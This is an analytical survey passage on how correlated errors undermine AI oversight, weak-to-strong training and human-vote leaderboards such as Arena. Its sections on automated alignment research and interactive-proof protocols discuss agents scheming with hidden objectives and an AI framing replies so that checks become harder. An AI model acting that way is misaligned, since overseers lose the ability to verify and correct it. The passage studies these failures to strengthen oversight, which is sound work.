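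These results make small models a doubtful substitute for people. Larger students copied the small models' mistakes less than smaller students did, which is encouraging. But a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may predict human errors much more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues made this point and suggested that future studies could use labels from third-graders.

### Which errors a student inherits

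Later research confirms that error rates alone are a poor guide, but patterned errors aren't always worse than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained medical-image classifiers on labels from BiomedCLIP, an AI model that matches images with text, and on correct labels with the same share flipped at random. It measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC by 0.08 to 0.20 more than random flips did on tissue slides and skin photographs, but by 0.03 to 0.04 less on chest X-rays.

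Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain how equally accurate supervisors can have different effects. Their main case is a student that can represent only certain patterns. The supervisor's squared error then splits into a part the student can represent, $C$, and a part it can't, $D$. The student filters out $D$ but has an error of its own, $A$, which would remain even with perfect labels. So

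$$\text{supervisor's error} = C + D, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + C.$$

The student does better than its supervisor only if $D$ is larger than $A$. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 if it cannot represent the larger component of the supervisors' errors, and 6 if it can. (Components of 4 and 1, with $A = 2$, would give these figures.) The result covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

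A developer can't determine $C$ and $D$ from the supervisors' labels. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in which labels are correct, so the supervisors give the same labels in both. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. A developer can't distinguish the two situations with unlimited unlabelled data, but can with some correct labels.

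A supervisor's errors are especially harmful when they overlap with the student's own. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that learn from labels they generate themselves, notes that label errors reinforce a model's mistakes when they are concentrated where the model is already wrong. Human supervision could have this problem if a model learns common misconceptions from human writing and then receives labels from people who share them.

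The amount of data and training matters too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports simulations in which a student trained on 75 labelled examples stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy, and one trained on 2,000 surpassed it. With 20,000, the student surpassed it early and then got worse as training continued. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training too long on weak labels. Under the usual assumption of random errors, more data and training should only help.

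Some researchers try to remove the harmful labels instead. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust the weak supervisor, and cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise training when new data differ from the old. Removing such labels requires a way to recognise them that doesn't rely on the supervisor's confidence.

### Checks that miss the same flaw

Supervisors can also divide a hard question into parts and combine the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the combined answer can be wrong even if every part is sound. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective.

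Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that the new agents are safe. If the papers are independent, together they are strong evidence. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, one mistake in that theory could undermine them all. Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated errors: agents with the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research with the same methods and assumptions.

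A small example shows how large the effect can be. Three checks each miss a flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all three checks share. Each check must then miss about 5.3% of the other flaws to keep its overall rate at 10%, and the probability that all three miss is

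$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.05.$$

The shared blind spot makes a complete miss fifty times as likely, even though each check is as accurate as before. Adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot reduce the chance of a complete miss below 5%.

Comparing the checks two at a time would reveal this problem, since each pair misses the same flaw 5.3% of the time instead of 1%, but it wouldn't always be enough. Even if each pair misses the same flaw exactly 1% of the time, as independent checks would, all three could miss it together 1% of the time, ten times the independent rate. This happens if the third check always fails when the other two do. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another in this way even when no two are correlated. The pattern can also change suddenly, for example if a new agent learns a strategy that was assumed to be impossible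 in many earlier papers.

Overlapping errors do harm here because a single working check would catch the flaw. In the chains that Engels and colleagues studied, every step has to succeed, so when failures occur together, more runs have no failures at all. Assuming that errors are independent can therefore make a set of backup checks look safer than it is and a chain of necessary steps look riskier than it is.

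Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine correlated probabilities. Prover-estimator debate does allow any correlation between errors in subclaims, but only for conclusions stable enough to hold in the worst case. For the three checks, the worst case is that they all miss the same 10% of flaws, so without further information, the three together guarantee no more than a single check does.

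### Error rates that the user has to supply

Some protocols avoid assuming independence by asking for an error rate at every step. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person questions an AI about a fixed claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and checks its replies. Two numbers describe the check in each round. The first, $q$, is an upper limit on how often a false claim passes a correctly performed check. The second, $c$, is a lower limit on how often the person performs the check correctly. A false claim passes the round with probability at most

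$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q),$$

and passes $n$ such rounds with probability at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. A further number, for how often an honest AI answers adequately, affects only the guarantee for true claims.

Sometimes $q$ can be worked out from the structure of the task. If a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict passes at most 99% of the time. With $c = 0.9$, $\bar{q}$ is 0.991, and the organiser must require 332 passed checks to bring the probability of accepting a false claim below 5%. By then, the organiser's own mistakes could have caused almost any true claim to be rejected. The method works better for tasks with stronger checks. One random test exposes a wrong matrix product at least half the time, so requiring five passed tests limits the probability of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, if the person performs each test correctly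 about 99% of the time.

The theorem doesn't require independent rounds, because each limit must hold after every possible history. This makes the limits much more demanding than ordinary error rates. In the blind-spot example, entering 10% for each check would be wrong. The third check misses 95% of the flaws that the first two missed, so the correct figures are 10%, 53% and 95%, which again multiply to 5%. The protocol is stricter still, since its guarantee covers each false claim separately. Every check fails on a claim in the blind spot, so no limit below 100% is valid for that claim.

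An ordinary user can't measure $c$, because they would have to know which of their own checks were wrong. A developer could plant errors and count how many of them people catch, but Zhang and colleagues say that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks doesn't establish the limit. An AI could give accurate replies in a form that makes the check harder. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet measured the limit with human reviewers.

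Their simulations with AI reviewers, which didn't use the formal checks, suggest that such rates can vary considerably between question sets. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers without revision on a set of graduate-level science questions. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and only 25% of the right ones. A developer who relied on the rate from the first set would have underestimated the rate on the second by about half.

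*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also makes theoretical assumptions about the judge. In the paper, two AI consultants who disagree look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. The theory assumes that the judge rarely rejects an answer on which the consultants agree, and that a judge with no ability is equally likely to pick either of two competing answers.

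The first assumption held up well, since the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers the consultants agreed on. But this only measures how often the judge deferred to them. It was right on only about 63% of the questions, so more than a third of the agreements must have been on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps. Their method still beat ordinary debate, with an average accuracy of 62% against 49%, but assuming that the judge has a low error rate does not protect against errors the consultants share.

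### Making errors more independent

Developers can make some errors independent by design. The conference organiser's random draws are independent of one another whatever the AI does, because the organiser chooses them that way. For other errors, developers can vary the judges, the methods and the information each judge sees. One judge might read an AI's code, another might examine its internal activity, and a third might test its behaviour without knowing the others' results.

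A less accurate check can help more than a more accurate one if its errors differ from those of the existing checks. Suppose a developer adds a fourth check to the three above. If it misses 10% of flaws but has the same blind spot, the probability that all four miss a flaw stays at 5%. If it misses 30% but its errors are independent of the others, the probability falls to 1.5%. Li and Cai prove a similar result for supervisors whose labels a developer averages. The benefit of adding a supervisor depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the current mixture, counting only the errors that the student can inherit.

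The debate experiments provide some evidence for this, since AI judges on panels of different models were less likely to abandon a right answer than judges on panels of identical ones. But different models may have learned from much of the same text, and different methods may share an unnoticed assumption. Biases also don't necessarily cancel when they come from different sources. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that mixing two biased sources of data generally doesn't lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data.

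Li and Cai point out that comparing supervisors with one another doesn't reveal the errors they all share. Bowkis and colleagues mention that known correlations could be recorded in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A developer could also rely on a few key papers instead of hundreds, which simplifies the correlations but requires trusting whoever selects the papers.

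A developer needs cases with known answers to measure shared errors directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research projects that were completed after the agents' training data ended, so that the developer knows the results but the agents don't. Such tests could show how often several checks miss the same flaw. But they can include only flaws that somebody eventually found, and flaws in a blind spot that everyone shares are the least likely to be found.

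## Human votes and labels in the evaluation of AI systems

Assumptions about human noise also affect which AI systems people consider best. The best-known public ranking comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Other evaluations rely on labels. For example, several annotators mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and researchers combine the marks.

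### From votes to a leaderboard

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each AI model $i$ has one score $\theta_i$. Arena says it chose this method because it is well proven for paired comparisons, efficient to compute and easy to extend. It then converts the scores to an Elo scale:

$$E_i = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i + \text{constant}.$$

A 100-point lead on Chatbot Arena means an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%. The constant added to every score is arbitrary. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, report that Chatbot Arena set it by fixing the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

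The formula does not account for ties, which have made up over a third of the votes on Chatbot Arena. The site counted each win as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss. Suppose A wins 40% of its comparisons with B, loses 20% and ties 40%. Under this rule, A has a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties would give A odds of 2 to 1 and a lead of 120 points.

A model by the statistician Roger Davidson gives ties their own probability. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, fitted it to votes on where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, with an extra term for the order of presentation. Without that term, and with $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the strengths of the two options,

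$$P(A \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) : P(B \text{ wins}) = v_A : \nu\sqrt{v_A v_B} : v_B.$$

A larger $\nu$ means more ties, and ties are most common between equally strong options. In the example, $\nu$ is 1.41 and A leads by 120 points. No way of handling ties can show whether the voter found the answers equally good or couldn't judge them.

If votes are independent, the standard error of a new model's score is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents with known scores. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±22 points. Ten thousand votes would give ±7.

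Arena also publishes a rank spread, the range of ranks that the intervals allow. If the top three models score 1,500 ± 8, 1,495 ± 8 and 1,480 ± 5, the first two both have a spread of 1 to 2, so they count as tied.

### Why Bradley-Terry suits leaderboards better than reward models

Leaderboards, unlike reward-model datasets, have many votes for few models, so random errors average out and analysts can compare predicted win rates with observed ones. The logistic and Gaussian curves also agree when models are close in strength, as the leading ones are.

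However, more votes cannot fix a score that combines results on different kinds of prompts. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of writing prompts. A leads by 35 Elo points if half the prompts are about coding and the rest about writing, but B leads by 28 if only a fifth are about coding. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model's rating could therefore change because the users changed, even if the model stayed the same.

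The ranking can also depend on which opponents a model meets, because the fitted ranking follows Borda scores (average win rates against opponents) when voters have different preferences. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 the site has given battles less weight the more frequently they appear. This corrects for uneven sampling of opponents, but the ranking still depends on who votes, what they ask and which models are included.

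### Twenty votes from the same person

The usual intervals also assume that every vote is independent. Suppose a user casts $m$ votes that bear on the same comparison, each with variance $s^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the user's average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m s^2 + m(m-1)\rho s^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

If votes were independent, the variance would be $s^2/m$. With 20 votes per user and a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same user, the variance is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as large, so the intervals should be $\sqrt{2.9} \approx 1.7$ times as wide. An interval of ±10 points becomes ±17, and 58,000 votes contain as much information as 20,000 independent ones.

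Very active users make this worse. If 90% of users cast 10 votes and 10% cast 110, the average is still 20, but the heavy users cast most of the votes. The factor of 2.9 rises to 7.4, so the intervals should be 2.7 times as wide.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the figure of 20 votes may overstate the problem. A user who votes on 20 different pairs of models adds little correlated error to any one model's score, unless they favour a style that several of the models share. Analysts can account for correlation among a user's votes by resampling whole users instead of single votes when computing the intervals. Arena's changelog describes resampling the dataset, then switching to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals, but doesn't mention any adjustment for repeat voters.

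*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that removing duplicates in about 197,000 conversations from late 2024 and early 2025 cut the number of prompts by 20%. Arena has since limited the most frequent prompts, which discards around 10% of votes, and it removes users whose voting looks statistically anomalous.

### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check.

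| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry fit, and removing these two votes put that version ahead of another version of GPT-4.

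The change in leader after removing two votes mainly shows that the two versions were almost tied. For a model with 4,000 votes, removing a loss that had a predicted probability of 10% raises its score by about 0.2 points, while the score's standard error is about 6 points. Two removals could change the leader only if the gap was under half a point. Basketball rankings are fragile in the same way, even though game results don't depend on human votes. Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on confidence intervals could also change, and some models lost sole possession of first place. This is not very surprising, because any cut-off will have cases that only just pass.

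MT-bench was the most stable, which Huang and colleagues think is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. However, it also compares only six models. They recommend using prompts that better distinguish between models. In November 2025, Arena added a leaderboard based on its most expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious threat than accidental fragility. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top rankings, and another in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

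### Testing many versions and releasing one

A developer can also gain from noise by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each has 1,000 votes, the best score will be about 22 points too high by luck alone.

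The size of the real advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in its summary of findings that testing 10 versions gains about 100 points in a simulation, but its main text says that 20 versions gain about 50. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The standard-error formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

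The critics also ran a real test by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, since the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a reader who looked only at the ranks would have been misled. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors.

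Fresh votes remove the luck from a selected score but not a real advantage in winning votes. LMArena considers that advantage good because it helps developers find their best models, but whether it is good depends on whether the votes measure what users care about. Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

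*The Leaderboard Illusion* also trained a small model on different amounts of arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 arena prompts, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge decided the Arena-Hard results, so they don't show what human voters would have preferred.

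The critics wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer could test privately, for example to three at a time. As of April 2026, Arena still let developers test several versions and shared the results with them privately. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for scores that were high by chance, but developers can still select for whatever voters reward.

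### Adjusting for style

Voters' preference for long answers is at least partly a shared bias, so it doesn't average out. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024), by the researchers who then ran Arena, adjusted the site's scores by adding terms for differences in style between the two answers, such as length and the use of headings and lists. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same style. The ranking changed, and Arena reports that length had by far the largest effect.

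The adjustment works only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and it can remove credit for useful detail along with the bias towards length. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with a later adjustment for positive tone, because a positive tone may be correlated with quality. In August 2025 the site went back to the plain model for its search leaderboard, because style had a different effect on search tasks.

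In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), from a rival leaderboard, describes adjustments for length, formatting and loading time.

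### Leaderboards as businesses

Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include developers whose models it ranks, so Arena has a financial interest in keeping them satisfied. In October it raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that its competitor Yupp had closed in March despite attracting more than 1.3 million users.

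Arena also now uses measures other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models by what happens in real working sessions, such as whether users download the files or correct the model. An Alignment Index followed in October, covering unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task.

These measures avoid some voting biases but require their own assumptions. Until September 2026, the "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit, and Arena changed the formula. Arena now uses an AI judge to detect failed computer commands, so the judge's errors also affect the ranking.

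### Majority votes and the Dawid-Skene model

When annotators label answers as correct or incorrect, the simplest way to combine their labels is a majority vote, which treats all annotators as equally reliable. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed an alternative in 1979. Their model gives each annotator $k$ an error table, with an entry $\pi^k_{t\ell}$ for the probability that the annotator gives label $\ell$ when the true label is $t$. If $p_t$ is the share of items whose true label is $t$, an item's labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ have probability

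$$\sum_t p_t \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi^k_{t\ell_k}.$$

Each annotator's table can be estimated without knowing the true labels. The usual procedure provisionally treats the majority votes as the true labels and estimates the tables from them. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, and correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The first annotator marks an answer incorrect and the others mark it correct. The odds that it is incorrect are

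$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 8.4,$$

or 89%, although the majority vote says it is correct. The tables can also handle an annotator who leans one way. If someone wrongly rejects 30% of correct answers but accepts only 2% of incorrect ones, their acceptance is strong evidence and their rejection is weak evidence.

The product in the formula is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If annotators share an error, the model can infer the wrong label. Suppose five annotators check 1,000 answers. All five accept the 800 correct answers and reject 100 with obvious mistakes. The other 100 each contain a subtle mistake that only the fifth annotator, an expert, notices.

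The model's best fit is that those 100 answers are correct, the first four annotators never err, and the expert wrongly rejects 11% of correct answers. This explanation exactly reproduces the frequency of every combination of labels, so the labels alone would not reveal the problem. Golden questions could expose it only if they included that kind of mistake.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators shared an error, rating answers with factual mistakes above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges better at assessing facts but didn't significantly improve crowdsourced ratings.

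### BBQ and unreliable raters

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, apply a related idea to paired votes. Their method, BBQ, gives each rater $r$ a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(r \text{ picks } A \text{ over } B) = q_r\,\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1 - q_r}{2}.$$

BBQ in effect adopts Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, but with a separate lapse rate for each person. It alternates between estimating which votes were informed and updating the scores and rater qualities. For a rater with $q = 0.8$, a vote that is 90% likely under the scores has an 88% chance of being informed. A vote for the other option has only a 44% chance, so it counts about half as much.

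Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on human comparisons of chatbots and compressed images. They repeatedly resampled each dataset and checked how often the method picked the same winner as on the full data. The differences were largest on a new image dataset, which included raters who had passed a quality screen and raters who had not.

| Raters | Bradley-Terry without rater quality | Earlier rater-quality method | BBQ |
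|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| All | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because each method was compared with its own full ranking. The only outside check was whether a method ranked the uncompressed original image first, as it should, and with unscreened raters only BBQ did. The full rankings differed much less between methods than the winners did, and on MT-bench all three methods always found the same winner.

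BBQ needs several raters with several votes each, so it provides little information about a visitor who votes once. It assumes that comparisons are independent. It also gives each rater a quality between 0 and 1, which can't describe someone who consistently gives the opposite of the right answer. Raters got higher quality scores the more they agreed with the final ranking. This is reasonable for judging image compression, where careful people mostly see the same defects. On questions of taste, BBQ would treat a careful person with unusual preferences as if they were guessing.

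### Agreement as a ceiling

Researchers often test an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, and treat the rate at which people agree with one another as the best it could achieve, but a judge can exceed that rate on questions where people reasonably differ. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, two random people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person with probability $p$ (if $p$ is at least one half). For $p = 0.75$, the rates are 62.5% and 75%. The judge scores higher because it never picks the minority's favourite, not because it has better judgement than people. A judge that picked A 75% of the time would reflect people's preferences more faithfully but would score only 62.5%.

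Disagreement over taste can also hide errors of fact. Suppose half the questions are factual, with 95% of people giving the right answer, and the other half are matters of taste that split people evenly.

| Compared with a random person | Factual questions | Taste questions | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 90.5% | 50% | 70% |
| Judge with no factual errors | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
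| Judge wrong on 10% of facts | 86% | 50% | 68% |

The last judge makes twice as many factual errors as a typical person, yet its overall agreement is only two points below the human rate. Using a majority label as the truth doesn't solve this. If people split 52 to 48 on a question, a panel of three picks the more popular answer only 53% of the time, so whether a judge is marked correct on that question is close to random.

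High agreement can also come from shared biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted an AI judge's verdicts to predict what they would have been if the answers had been equally long. The rank correlation between its leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had favoured length more than voters did, but it can't show whether the voters' remaining preferences reflect quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) compared AI judges' preferences with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation.

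Ai and colleagues collected 18,576 human judgements of answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and they kept ties as a valid response. When they estimated the preferred positions from two random halves of the data, the overall preferences matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. People can disagree about many single pairs and still produce a stable average, so, as they note, this figure is not a ceiling on how well a judge could predict individual votes.

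Even the most stable of the eight AI judges tested reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two answers swapped places. This is a failure regardless of one's view of advertisements, because a consistent judge would prefer the same answer in either position or call a tie both times. The judges also agreed little with one another and preferred different positions from the human annotators. A much smaller model trained on the human votes predicted held-out votes better than all eight judges, so the human preferences were not mere noise.

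On contested questions, a developer could compare the judge's probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer. If people split almost evenly, a judge that gave the more popular answer 52% would score much better than one that gave it 99%. This comparison requires several votes on each question, which many evaluation datasets don't have.
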